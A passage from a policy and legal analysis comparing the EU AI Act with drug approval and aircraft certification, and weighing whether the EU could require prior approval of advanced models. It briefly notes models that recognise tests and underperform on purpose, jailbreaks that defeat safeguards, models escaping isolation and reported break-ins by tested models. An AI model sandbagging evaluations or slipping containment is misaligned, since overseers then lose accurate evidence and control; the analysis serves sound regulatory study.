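A regulator worried about a model's abilities might look for a privacy breach as a reason to stop it. The European Data Protection Board made this somewhat easier in a December 2024 opinion. It said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that authorities can in some cases order a developer to erase a model it trained unlawfully. If a model's weights contain personal data, publishing them may also count as processing personal data, which could give a privacy regulator a basis for stopping an open release as well as a chatbot.

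Suppose the developer in the earlier example plans to publish its model's weights on 15 June 2027, and an authority learns that the model helps people make a nerve agent. The authority cannot ban publication for that reason, because instructions for making a chemical weapon are not personal data. It would have to find a breach of the GDPR and show that a ban was a proportionate response. If it was really acting because of the weapon, the developer could accuse it of misusing its powers.

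The developer could also remove the grounds for the ban without making the model safer. OpenAI got ChatGPT back online in Italy within a month by changing its privacy notices, user controls and age checks. A developer that fixed similar faults could publish a model that still explained how to make the nerve agent.

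## How medicines are approved before sale

In the EU, a drug company cannot sell a new medicine until a public authority has decided that it is safe enough and authorised it. Under the AI Act, the developer decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

Researchers, politicians and heads of AI companies have suggested that the most advanced models should need approval before release, as medicines do. Drug law shows how an authority can get evidence before a product reaches the public. But it relies on clinical trials, and nobody has a test for general-purpose models that predicts harm nearly as well.

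### Permission to test on people

A company needs its first approval years before it can sell a medicine. After studying a compound in the laboratory and in animals, it must get permission to test it in people. It can submit one application for trials in up to 30 European countries, and each country decides for its own territory. The European Medicines Agency's *Key figures in 2025* reports nearly 13,000 initial applications and more than 10,600 authorised trials since this system began in 2022.

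A trial can sometimes go ahead without a decision from a national authority. The countries assess the scientific part of the application jointly, and if one of them misses its deadline to decide, the joint conclusion counts as its decision. There is no equivalent rule for selling the medicine.

Trials usually begin with a small group of people, to look for serious side effects and find a suitable dose. In the large trials that follow, researchers typically assign patients at random to the new drug, an existing treatment or a placebo. If the groups fare differently, the drug is probably the reason. The company designs and pays for the trials, but it can ask EMA whether its plan would produce useful evidence. EMA received 647 such requests in 2025.

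### The agency's opinion and the Commission's decision

National authorities can approve some medicines, but companies must use the EU's central procedure for many new ones, including gene therapies and new substances for treating cancer. A single authorisation then covers the whole EU.

EMA's committee for human medicines has up to 210 days to assess an application. If it has questions, the clock stops until the company answers. The committee then gives its opinion to the European Commission, which makes the legal decision within 67 days. In 2025, the whole procedure took 421 days on average. The two limits add up to 277 days, so if both bodies kept to them, companies took at least 144 days on average to answer questions. Under an accelerated procedure for medicines that address an unmet need, the total was 209 days.

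The Commission must refuse authorisation if the company has not properly or sufficiently demonstrated the medicine's quality, safety or efficacy. Inconclusive evidence is therefore enough for refusal, and nobody has to show that the medicine is harmful.

In 2025 the committee gave 104 positive opinions and 7 negative ones, and companies withdrew 22 applications, according to EMA's *Human medicines in 2025* (2026). The agency's annual report counts 20 withdrawals, perhaps because it includes only those made before the committee gave an opinion. Most of those 20 applications did not contain enough data to support an authorisation.

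The seven refusals understate how often applications fail, because companies often withdraw before the committee can refuse. Counting withdrawals, 29 of 133 applications failed, or about 22 per cent. The rate for new medicines is probably higher, because 51 of the 104 positive opinions were for generics or biosimilars, which closely follow medicines already on sale. The figures also exclude drugs that companies abandoned during trials.

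A company can ask the committee to re-examine a negative opinion. The maker of Rezurock, a treatment for a complication of transplants, did so and received a positive opinion in January 2026.

Eight of the positive opinions were for conditional authorisations, which allow a medicine for an unmet need to be sold on less complete clinical data than usual. The company must supply the missing data afterwards. The authorisation lasts one year and can be renewed. Two other medicines received positive opinions under "exceptional circumstances", a route for cases when complete data cannot be obtained, for instance because the disease is very rare.

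### The reform of 2026

The EU has adopted new medicines legislation, but most of it doesn't apply yet. Parliament gave its final approval on 25 November 2026, and Regulation (EU) 2026/2648 and Directive (EU) 2026/2649 appeared in the Official Journal on 3 December. They enter into force on 23 December 2026, and most provisions apply from December 2028, according to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026) by EPTRI, a research network for children's medicines. Until then, companies mainly follow the existing rules in Regulation 726/2004 and Directive 2001/83/EC.

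Europa Press' *La UE publica la reforma farmacéutica, que se aplicará en su mayoría* (2026) reports that the EU's pharmaceutical reform will shorten EMA's assessment from 210 days to 180. The reform still requires authorisation before sale. From 23 December, it also provides for regulatory "sandboxes", controlled arrangements for developing and authorising innovative products that the ordinary rules would keep out. So even after decades of experience, drug law has needed special arrangements for products that don't fit its standard procedure.

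### Monitoring and removal

Trials can miss rare side effects, so the authorities keep monitoring medicines after approval. They received more than 1.7 million reports of suspected side effects in 2025. EMA reviewed 1,201 possible warning signs that year, and its safety committee assessed 60 of them. Of these, 26 led to changes in the information for doctors and patients.

The authorities can also suspend or withdraw a medicine. EMA's committee temporarily suspended the sickle cell disease drug Oxbryta in September 2024. In 2025 it recommended keeping the suspension because recent trials had shown more sudden pain episodes and deaths among patients taking it.

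The burden of proof shifts to the authority, though, when it wants to remove a medicine, as the Court of First Instance explained in *Artegodan GmbH and Others v Commission of the European Communities* (2002). The case concerned appetite suppressants such as amfepramone and phentermine, which doctors had prescribed for many years. In 1996 the Commission allowed them to stay on sale with restrictions, including a three-month limit on treatment. Patients lost 2 to 5 kilograms on average, but regained the weight as soon as they stopped taking the drugs.

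In March 2000 the Commission ordered member states to withdraw the drugs. Its scientific advisers now believed that an obesity drug should work over the long term. They had no new evidence about these drugs and relied on what they described as a new consensus among doctors.

The Court annulled the orders. It held that a company applying for authorisation must prove that its medicine works and is safe. Once the medicine is authorised, the law presumes that its benefits outweigh its risks, and the authority must show otherwise. "Solid and convincing evidence" that raises reasonable doubts can be enough, even without certainty. But the doubts must normally come from new data, which does not include a change of opinion among doctors.

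If the only long trial of a slimming pill is inconclusive, the authority can refuse to approve the pill for that reason. But once it has approved the pill knowing about the trial, it generally can't use the same trial to withdraw the approval.

The companies also won on the more basic ground that the Commission had no power to order these withdrawals. In its press release, the Court of First Instance stressed that the Community "cannot act beyond the powers conferred on it". The Court of Justice dismissed the Commission's appeal in 2003 on that ground alone, so the result did not depend on the passages on proof, although EU courts have often cited them since. The case is an awkward precedent for the Commission's emergency power over AI models, because the aim of protecting public health did not make up for the Commission's lack of power.

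Artegodan later sued for damages. According to Salvatore (2017), in *An Illegitimate Decision to Withdraw Medicinal Products from the Market*, the unlawful withdrawal did not by itself entitle the company to compensation. The same might apply to an AI developer whose launch the Commission had unlawfully blocked.

### Medicines and models compared

The table compares a new medicine in the central procedure with a model that has systemic risk under the AI Act.

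| | New medicine | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| If the authority stays silent before sale | The medicine stays off the market | The developer may release the model |
| Burden of proof before sale | The company must prove quality, safety and efficacy | The developer must assess and reduce risks, but the Commission must justify any attempt to stop it |
| Who decides on release | The Commission, after EMA's opinion | The developer |
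| Who controls the testing | The company runs the trials, with permission from national authorities | The developer, though the Commission can also test the model in some circumstances |
| Burden of proof for removal | The authority | The Commission |

Medicines law and the AI Act differ most before sale and are fairly similar afterwards. A drug company must prove its case to the authority before its product is presumed acceptable, whereas an AI developer's model is presumed acceptable from the first day of sale without such proof. The Commission may therefore have to justify withdrawing a model that no official ever found acceptable.

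Most of the companies that withdrew their applications in 2025 didn't have enough data, so they couldn't sell their medicines. A developer with equally little evidence about a model might be breaching its duties under Article 55, but its model would be on sale while the Commission tried to establish the breach.

The AI Act's testing rules are stronger than drug law's in one way. EMA relies mostly on the company's own trial results to judge whether a medicine works, whereas the Commission can examine a model directly and may get access to its weights. This is of limited help before release, because it is doubtful whether the Commission can demand access then.

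The Commission also depends less on scientific advice when it deals with models than when it deals with medicines. In *Artegodan*, the Court observed that the Commission must consult the expert committee because it cannot assess medicines scientifically itself, and that an unlawful opinion from the committee makes the Commission's decision unlawful too. Models are assessed by the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, and the Commission can ask for a model's withdrawal without an opinion from its scientific panel.

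### Proposals to copy drug approval

The history of American drug approval begins with a mass poisoning in 1937. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) recounts how a company sold a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide after checking its flavour, appearance and smell. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died.

A year later, Congress required companies to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that new drugs were safe. But the FDA had only 60 days to object, and if it did nothing the company could start selling. Congress replaced this standstill with an authorisation rule in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, mostly outside the United States. The FDA now had to approve a new drug before it could be sold. The European Community adopted its own authorisation rule in 1965.

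Salvador puts American AI developers in roughly the same position as drug companies before 1937, because any safety tests before release were voluntary. That comparison is too harsh for the EU in 2026. Article 55 makes risk assessment compulsory, but the EU has nobody to approve the results.

*Certified Safe* proposes an approval process that starts before training:

1. A developer that plans to train a model above a computing threshold applies for permission. It describes the model, the timetable and the security measures, and estimates how the model's abilities will grow.
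2. During training, the regulator monitors progress. Testing the model at intermediate checkpoints would reveal whether its abilities are growing as predicted. Meanwhile, the regulator lists the requirements for release and the developer proposes experiments to show that the model meets each one.
3. After training, the developer carries out the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator sets out how the developer may release it and which safety measures must continue.

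Salvador based most of this scheme on aircraft certification, but the sequence also resembles drug approval, with permission to experiment, agreed tests, a decision and later monitoring. Its first step would fit the EU's existing rules fairly well. Developers already have to estimate the computation for a large training run in advance and notify the Commission, and under Salvador's scheme they would also have to wait for an answer.

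Training, however, only loosely resembles a clinical trial. Drug companies need permission for a trial because it exposes people to a compound, which they can usually make and study in a laboratory without that permission. The nearest equivalent to starting a trial might be when a developer connects a model to the internet or lets staff use it as an agent. A rule that applied only at release would not have prevented the break-ins of summer 2026.

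Salvador argues for starting earlier because anyone who steals a model's weights has the model, even if its developer has never used it. This is a good reason to check security before training begins, but a weaker reason for the regulator to judge the model's abilities then, when there is no model to test.

Salvador acknowledges that the scheme also has weaknesses. A developer might use a model internally without permission, and a computing threshold might cover harmless models. The main weakness is that regulators would need a complete list of safety requirements and reliable experiments to show that a model met them.

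Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, are more sceptical. Daniel Carpenter is a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA. They argue that simply copying drug approval would suit advanced AI poorly, for four main reasons: the product is hard to define, the harms are too uncertain for anyone to put sensible probabilities on them, the risks can spread from one place to another, and many actors shape a model during its life. They leave open the possibility of approval later, since better tests and experience with other AI rules could remove some of these obstacles.

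### A product without a defined use

EMA approves a medicine for a particular use, such as treating a certain cancer in adults. A company that wants to promote it for another use has to apply again, and in 2025 the committee recommended 89 such extensions. A general-purpose model has no comparable list of uses, and the same model might be used to write a school essay or to attack a company's network.

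This objection is strong against certifying a model as safe in general, but weaker against a narrower approval. A regulator could ask only whether the model gives substantial help with a few severe harms, such as making a nerve agent. It could start with the four risks that the Code of Practice requires its signatories to examine. Medicines aren't confined to their approved uses either, but a doctor who prescribes one for another condition takes responsibility for the choice.

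It would still be difficult to weigh a model's benefits against its risks. A cancer drug can deserve approval despite terrible side effects, because the patients who bear the risk also stand to gain. If a model helps someone make a nerve agent, the victims may never have used the model. Drug regulators have some experience with harm to outsiders, but such cases are unusual for medicines and would be central for AI. In 2025, EMA recommended removing some uses of azithromycin, a common antibiotic, partly to slow the spread of resistant bacteria, which can infect people who never took the drug.

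Medicines also differ from AI models in how many companies shape the final product. A drug company holds the authorisation and controls what goes into the tablet, whereas one company may train an AI model, a second may retrain it and a third may connect it to tools. A regulator that approved the original model would have approved only part of what the customer eventually uses.

### Outcomes that trials can measure

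Clinical trials allow companies to quantify a risk. Suppose 3,000 patients take a new drug and none suffers liver failure. If the true risk for each patient is *p*, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − *p*)^3000, which falls below 5 per cent once *p* is higher than about 1 in 1,000. The company can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the risk is no greater than about 1 in 1,000, as long as future patients are like those in the trial.

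Suppose testers send a model 3,000 dangerous requests and it refuses them all. The same formula gives the same figure, but the figure is nearly worthless because an attacker doesn't send typical requests. He tries one trick after another until something works, and then he can publish it for others to copy. Testers who imitate attackers do better, but a more skilled person might still break safeguards that they couldn't. A model may also be able to recognise a test and underperform on purpose, whereas a drug can't change its behaviour because it is in a trial.

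Something like a clinical trial could measure some harms from models. Researchers could randomly assign novices to attempt harmless laboratory tasks with or without a model's help, and compare the results. This would give a regulator useful evidence about whether the model helps people make biological weapons. A trial for loss of human control is much harder to devise, because it may happen only once and under conditions that nobody has tried.

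The deep uncertainty Carpenter and Ezell describe about how dangerous a model is could instead be a reason to make the developer prove its safety, as *Artegodan* requires of a drug company. But the rule works for medicines because a company with a good drug can normally produce the proof. If no AI developer could, a regulator would have to either refuse every advanced model or approve models on evidence that meant little. This seems to be the most serious objection to copying drug approval today, though better tests would weaken it.

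### A product that keeps changing

Drug companies also change their products, and the legal requirements depend on how important the change is. A company can make minor changes and report them afterwards. It must notify the authority of moderate changes, and may go ahead if the authority does not object within 30 days. Major changes need approval. AI regulators could sort model updates in the same way, so the fact that models change is not a decisive objection to requiring approval before release.

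Sorting updates by risk would be harder for AI models than for medicines, though. A new supplier of tablet coating obviously matters less than a new dose. But a small amount of extra training can remove safeguards that took months to build into a model, so the size of a change is a poor guide to its danger.

Delay is a more practical problem. If an AI developer applied for approval on 15 June 2027 and the procedure took as long as the 2025 average for medicines, the decision would come on 9 August 2028. Even at the average for accelerated cases, it would come on 10 January 2028. Drug companies can tolerate such delays because a successful medicine may sell for many years under patent protection, whereas a leading AI model may be out of date within months.

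An AI regulator might not need that long, because it would not have to wait for patients to recover or relapse. It could also follow the model during training, as Salvador proposes, instead of starting with an unfamiliar application. It would have far fewer applicants than EMA has. But it would need enough people who could judge the evidence, and the AI Office is already short of them.

Conditional authorisation may be the part of drug law most worth copying. A regulator could let a developer supply a new model to a limited group, such as twelve banks, while outside experts gathered more evidence, then widen or end the permission depending on what they found. This would suit a model that customers reach through an API, but not one with open weights, which the developer couldn't take back if the evidence turned out to be unfavourable.

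## How aircraft designs are certified before flight

Aircraft designs, like medicines, need official approval before use, but aviation authorities leave much more of the checking to the manufacturer than medicines regulators do. An aviation authority could not repeat every calculation behind an airliner, so it approves the company's engineering organisation, examines the parts of the design that concern it most, and relies on the company for the rest. An authority that licensed AI models would probably have to do the same, because developers employ far more specialists than any regulator.

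*Regulation (EU) 2018/1139* (European Parliament and Council, 2018) requires an aircraft design to have a type certificate, which confirms that the design meets the safety requirements. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been responsible for these certificates since 2003. Part 21, an annex to *Commission Regulation (EU) No 748/2012* (European Commission, 2012), sets out the detailed procedure.

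### Approving the company and agreeing the requirements

A company that wants to certify a large aircraft must first obtain a design organisation approval. It must show that it has enough qualified staff, a system for finding and reducing hazards, and people who independently verify the evidence that a design complies. A separate function monitors whether the company follows its procedures. EASA must approve any significant change to this system before the company makes it. By contrast, a signatory to the AI Code of Practice can rewrite its safety framework and tell the AI Office up to five business days later.

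EASA then sets the certification basis, the list of requirements that the design must meet. It starts with the published specifications in force when the company applies, and adds special conditions for any new feature that those specifications don't adequately cover. An application for a large aeroplane is normally valid for five years. If a company applied in June 2027 but could not finish until June 2034, it could ask for an extension. It would then have to meet the specifications in force on a date no earlier than June 2029.

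The company also proposes how it will show compliance with each requirement and how closely EASA should check the work. EASA makes the final decision on how closely to check, based on how likely the company is to have missed a problem and how much harm the problem could do. It takes into account the novelty and complexity of the design and the company's record. An experienced manufacturer with a conventional wing can therefore expect less scrutiny than a newcomer with an unusual flight-control system.

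### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation specifications can be very exact. According to *Certification of Aircraft, Design and Production*, no single fault in an aircraft system may cause a catastrophic failure, and the probability of such a failure must be about one in a billion per flight hour.

Regulators derived that figure from accident records. Older airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, and assumed that an airliner had about 100 possible catastrophic system failures. The limit for each failure was therefore 10^-6 × 0.1 ÷ 100, or 10^-9 per flight hour.

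No manufacturer can confirm that the failure rate is low enough by flying the aircraft, because it would need about three billion hours without a failure to be 95 per cent confident. For most new types, Part 21 requires at least 150 flight hours to show reliability, or 300 if the type of turbine engine is new. If a particular failure doesn't occur in 150 hours, that shows only that its rate is probably below one in 50 hours.

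Engineers calculate a system's risk of failure from the failure rates of its parts. If each of two sensors fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is about one in ten billion. Ground and flight tests then check the assumptions behind these calculations.

Nobody can yet certify a general-purpose AI model the way regulators certify an aircraft design. A model has no separate components with known failure rates, and its safeguards may not fail independently, because one prompt might get past both the model's training and an outside filter. The AI Act also sets no figure for acceptable risk, and few agreed standards exist for testing models. Reports of serious incidents may gradually provide an accident record, but for the worst harms, such as a chemical attack, nobody would want to wait for enough accidents to calculate a rate.

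### Tests and certificates

EASA can review any data on compliance, and can witness or carry out any test. A company that applies for a certificate must open its facilities and records to EASA and arrange access to its suppliers. The company has little reason to resist, because it can't get a certificate without EASA's approval. An AI developer, by contrast, can dispute whether the Commission may test an unreleased model, and launch the model while the dispute continues.

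Before EASA witnesses a test, the company must state in writing whether the test article matches the proposed design. Nobody may then make a change that would invalidate that statement before the article reaches EASA. A similar rule for models would help ensure that evaluators test the version customers receive.

When the tests are complete, the manufacturer declares that the design complies and that it knows of no feature that would make the aircraft unsafe. EASA issues the type certificate if it has found no breach in the parts it chose to check and nobody has identified an unsafe feature. This is prior authorisation, since the manufacturer cannot proceed if EASA stays silent. But the manufacturer alone has checked much of the evidence.

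The type certificate covers the design. Each individual aircraft also needs a certificate of airworthiness from the country that registers it. For a new aircraft, an approved factory can normally get one by submitting a statement that the aircraft matches the certified design.

| Approval | What it covers | Who gives it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design organisation approval | The company's engineering and safety management | EASA | No fixed limit |
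| Type certificate | The design | EASA | No fixed limit |
| Certificate of airworthiness | One aircraft | The country of registration | No fixed limit |
| Permit to fly | Flights by an aircraft without normal certification, for a stated purpose | A national authority or an approved company | Normally up to 12 months |

EU aviation law has lighter rules for small aircraft, which could do less damage. Instead of obtaining a certificate, the designer of a two-seat aeroplane that weighs no more than 1,200 kilograms and has no jet engine can declare that the design complies.

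### Permission for test flights

A new aircraft has to fly before anyone can certify it, so Part 21 provides a permit to fly. The applicant must state the purpose of the flights and explain how the aircraft falls short of the normal requirements. It must also propose conditions, such as where the aircraft may fly and who may be on board, and show that the aircraft can fly safely under them. For test flights, the permit lasts up to 12 months.

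An approved design organisation can often approve the conditions for a flight and issue the permit itself. It must write down the conditions before the flight and send the authority a copy of the permit within three days of issuing it. An organisation that misuses the right to issue permits can lose it.

The AI Act largely excludes research and testing before release, so a developer needs no comparable permit to test a model that can hack into computers. Before the tests that led to the break-in at Hugging Face, a permit might have required OpenAI to explain how it would contain its models. That might not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI could have believed in safeguards that didn't work. But officials would have had a record of what the company promised and a clear rule to enforce if it broke the permit's conditions.

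An AI permit would not have to cover all research. An aircraft manufacturer can calculate, simulate and test parts on the ground without a permit to fly. Similarly, AI developers might be allowed to test models on isolated computers without a permit, but need one when a model could reach outside systems. That line would be hard to draw for a model that can get around the isolation on its own.

### Changes to a certified design

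Every change to a certified design needs approval, apart from some standard changes to small aircraft. A change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on characteristics such as weight, strength, reliability or handling, and major otherwise.

Companies don't have to send every design change to EASA. An approved design organisation can classify changes and approve minor ones itself, as well as certain major ones if its approval allows. If a change is so extensive that almost the whole design needs a new investigation, the company must apply for a new type certificate. A company that wants to make a major change to another company's design needs a supplemental type certificate.

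An AI authority could borrow this arrangement and let trusted developers approve their own minor updates. Without something like it, requiring approval would be hard to reconcile with how often developers update their models. But updates would need to be classified by their effects, not by the amount of computation used to make them. The Commission's guidelines use computation to decide whether a company that modifies a model becomes its provider. In aviation, a cheap modification that affected safety would still be major.

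The effects of a change are also easier to predict in an aircraft than in an AI model. Engineers who replace a cabin lamp can usually show that the rudder will work as before. Further training can alter parameters throughout a model, so an update meant to make it better at writing code might also make it more likely to answer questions about weapons. A developer might have to repeat many safety tests to show that an update was minor.

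Certification also continues after the aircraft enters service. A manufacturer must report a possible unsafe condition within 72 hours of identifying it. If EASA finds that a defect makes an aircraft unsafe and probably affects others, it must issue an airworthiness directive. The directive names the aircraft, describes the danger and sets a deadline for inspections or repairs. The manufacturer proposes the solution and EASA approves it.

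Airlines must comply with these directives, whereas a request under Article 93 of the AI Act applies only to the model's provider.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Regulators certified the 737 MAX, but two of the aircraft later crashed within five months of each other. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed shortly after take-off, killing 157.

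The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, approved the MAX in 2017 as a change to the 737, which it first certified in 1967. EASA then validated the American approval. EASA's *Aircraft certification* describes this as the normal procedure, in which the authority in the manufacturer's home region does the main certification and authorities elsewhere validate it under international agreements.

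Boeing had added software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down if a sensor indicated it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. In both crashes, that sensor gave false readings and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The rule against single faults did not prevent this design because Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem, and so had classified the failure as less than catastrophic. Indonesia's accident investigators concluded in 2019 that the assumptions about pilots' reactions were wrong.

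American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to a manufacturer's own employees. For the 737 MAX, the FAA delegated much of the certification work on MCAS to Boeing. A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, including EASA, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate. The panel also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on employees who acted for the FAA.

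The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in June 2020 that the FAA didn't examine MCAS closely because Boeing had presented it as a modification of an existing system that would operate only in limited conditions. Boeing later increased the maximum distance MCAS could move the tail surface from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees per activation and extended the system to lower speeds, but did not send the FAA any certification documents detailing these changes. Some of the FAA's flight-test staff knew about them, but key certification engineers did not.

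Boeing also had a warning in its own test results. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS and considered the result catastrophic, according to a September 2020 report by the majority staff of the House of Representatives' transport committee. Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency.

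### Europe's separate review

EASA grounded the MAX on 12 March 2019, two days after the second crash and a day before the FAA did. It also issued a safety directive for foreign airlines. When the aircraft returned to service, EASA replaced that directive with *Safety Directive 2021-01* (2021), which bound companies from outside the EU that held an EASA certificate.

This time EASA went beyond validating the FAA's work. When it announced its proposed conditions for the aircraft's return, EASA (2020) said the effort had involved around 20 experts over around 20 months. If they all worked full time, that was about 33 person-years of work on one aircraft. The AI Office's unit for the most capable models had 36 staff when its powers took effect, so a review of that size would occupy the whole unit for about 11 months.

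AIAA's *EASA Clears Return of 737 MAX* (2021), which quotes an Associated Press report, lists the changes that EASA required, including new software, changes to the electrical system, maintenance checks, revised manuals and more crew training. Pilots had to train in a flight simulator so they would know how to react to typical failures. EASA's director, Patrick Ky, said the agency had carried out its assessment independently of Boeing and the FAA.

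EASA consulted the public on its proposed directive for 28 days and lifted the ban on 27 January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA lifted its own. The ban lasted 22 months, according to Reuters' *Boeing 737 MAX safe to return to service in Europe, regulator says* (2021). EASA continued to monitor the aircraft, and its *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) records that Boeing promised to propose further safety improvements.

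### Relying on the developer's evidence

The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX before passengers could fly on it, so prior authorisation does not guarantee safety. The reliability of that approval depended on how well the FAA understood the design. The FAA chose what to examine partly from Boeing's description, which presented the most dangerous new feature as a modest change.

Part 21 has some of the same weakness, because EASA decides how much to check based partly on the company's assessment of its own design. The company must report difficulties that could change that assessment, and EASA can then become more closely involved. But this depends on somebody at the company recognising and reporting the difficulty.

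The AI Office is in a similar position when it reads a developer's Model Report. If a developer describes a new ability as a small improvement, officials with little time will probably look elsewhere. The Code helps by requiring random samples of test results, which give the Office something other than the developer's conclusions. An authority that relied on developers' evidence would also need to know what had changed since each test and which assumptions the safety argument depended on.

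In December 2020, the US Congress required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA. It also barred the FAA from delegating certain work on critical design features until the agency had reviewed the assumptions about how people would react. For an AI model, a comparable assumption might be that users will notice bad advice, or that staff will stop an agent before it does damage.

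Authorities sometimes have good reason to delegate. Airliners became very safe under this system, and an authority that did all the work itself would struggle to recruit the engineers it needed and would still depend on the manufacturer for much of its information. An authority that delegates still needs enough expertise to challenge the developer on the most dangerous features, and the power to act quickly when its approval turns out to be mistaken. EASA had that power over the MAX, but the Commission's emergency power over models has a much weaker legal basis.

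### EASA's proposals for AI in aircraft

EASA is preparing to certify AI inside aircraft. EASA (2026) explains why its methods for ordinary software don't fully work for AI. Engineers normally break down what a system must do into detailed requirements for each part, then check each one. But a machine-learning system's behaviour depends on its training data and may be impossible to describe completely in this way. It may also change when conditions or the model change.

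EASA requires an applicant to specify what the AI system is for and the conditions in which it will operate. The applicant then need only show that the system works safely and reliably within those limits. The evidence covers how the applicant selected and labelled the training data, how the system copes with unusual situations, and how the operator will detect declining performance. The amount of evidence depends on the risk and on how much people rely on the system.

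The agency distinguishes four levels of AI:

- Level 0 gathers and analyses information without directly interacting with the user or influencing decisions.
- Level 1 helps people obtain information or make decisions.
- Level 2 takes decisions or actions under human oversight.
- Level 3 operates with little or no human intervention at the time.

On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI that covers Levels 1 and 2. The public had three months to comment, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. The proposal adapts the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to aviation. Article 108 of the Act requires the Commission to take those requirements into account when it makes aviation rules for AI used as a safety component, so manufacturers will meet them mainly through aviation law.

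Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* calls the proposal the first comprehensive attempt at a framework for AI across aviation, and lists transparency among the problems it addresses. EASA's conference paper calls for explanations that suit the safety and operational context. Such an explanation may be enough for a pilot who needs to know why an alarm has sounded, but it doesn't show that engineers understand everything the system might do.

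On 3 June 2026, EASA published a draft of another concept paper and invited comments until 12 August. The draft extended EASA's non-binding guidance to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards (EASA, 2026). EASA had also planned a second formal proposal for 2026, and in September *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the agency was moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation.

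The plans also cover AI tools that companies use on the ground. If an engineer uses a tool to check a safety calculation, the tool may need no approval of its own as long as someone else fully and independently verifies the result. If the company relies on the result without that verification, it would have to show that the tool is reliable enough for the risk.

These proposals would not require the developer of a general-purpose model to seek EASA's approval before releasing it. An aircraft manufacturer that wanted to use the model in a cockpit would have to justify that use, and would probably need information about the model's training that only its developer has. If the developer refused to provide it, EASA could withhold approval of the cockpit system, but the model would remain available for other uses.

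## Whether the EU could lawfully require approval of AI models

Parliament and the Council could probably require approval for the most capable AI models, as long as the rule covered models that companies want to supply in Europe and set out how to get approval. The EU already requires approval for medicines, aircraft designs and many food ingredients. The Court of Justice has upheld two such schemes for food, after a government challenged one and the industry challenged the other.

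Suppose Parliament and the Council amended the AI Act so that nobody could place a model with systemic risk on the EU market until the Commission had authorised it. Because they would adopt the rule themselves, it would avoid the doubts about implementing acts that affect the Commission's emergency power. It would still have to comply with the EU treaties and the Charter, and the EU's trading partners could object to it.

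### The internal market as a legal basis

The EU can legislate only where the treaties give it the power. The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows measures that bring national laws closer together so that the internal market works better. An approval rule would need the same basis, and an obvious objection is that creating a licensing procedure does not bring national laws closer together.

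The British government made this objection before the Court of Justice of the European Union in *United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland v European Parliament* (2005), usually called *Smoke Flavourings*. A 2003 regulation allowed companies to sell smoke flavourings for food only if the Commission had listed the underlying smoke product, after an opinion from the European Food Safety Authority. The United Kingdom argued that this system could not count as harmonisation because no member state could have created it alone.

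The Court disagreed. It held that legislators may choose the technique of harmonisation, especially for products that need scientific assessment, on two conditions. The law itself must settle the essential elements, and the procedure must lead to a harmonised result, with detailed rules for each stage and precise limits on the Commission's power to decide.

The smoke regulation met the first condition partly because it was specific about the wood, the combustion temperature and the chemical composition of the smoke. Nobody could write comparably detailed specifications for a safe AI model. But the United Kingdom had also complained that the regulation's main test, the absence of risks to human health, was too imprecise, and the Court accepted that test alongside the more detailed rules. A law that specified the harms, the evidence a developer must supply and the degree of certainty required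 would therefore have a good chance of surviving a legal challenge. A law that only required the Commission to authorise "safe" models would be much more vulnerable, as would one that let 27 national authorities each apply their own criteria.

Article 114 also requires a real connection with trade. In *Alliance for Natural Health and Others* (2005), the Court of Justice of the European Union repeated that differences between national laws are not enough by themselves and must obstruct trade or be likely to do so. This seems to make an approval rule harder to justify, because the AI Act already leaves member states little room to license models themselves.

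The Court dealt with a similar problem in *Czech Republic v Parliament and Council* (2019), which concerned stricter EU gun rules adopted after terrorist attacks. It held that once legislators have harmonised a field, they may adapt the law to new circumstances and knowledge. The break-ins of summer 2026 would reasonably count as new circumstances. Safety can also be the decisive reason for an internal market law, since the Court accepted in *Alliance for Natural Health* that such a law may even ban a product.

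The legal case is weaker for requiring a permit to *train* any very large model in the EU, because the requirement would cover models that never reach the market. The EU's regulation on clinical trials offers some support, because it rests on Article 114 together with a treaty provision on public health. But clinical trials produce evidence about medicines that companies hope to sell. For laboratory work on genetically modified micro-organisms, legislators relied on the treaty's environmental provisions instead of Article 114.

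A training permit might be lawful as the first stage of approval for a model intended for Europe. A permit for models that a developer uses only internally would be harder to defend, and a law whose main aim was to slow down AI research harder still. Legislators could try Article 352, which covers cases where the treaties provide no other power, but it requires unanimity in the Council, so one government could block the law.

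### Who could take the decision

Legislators might prefer an independent agency to the Commission, but EU law limits what an agency may decide. The limit goes back to *Meroni* (1958). An Italian steelmaker had challenged charges set by bodies using powers delegated by the executive of the European Coal and Steel Community. The Court held that the executive could delegate clearly defined powers, subject to strict review, but not wide discretion to make policy.

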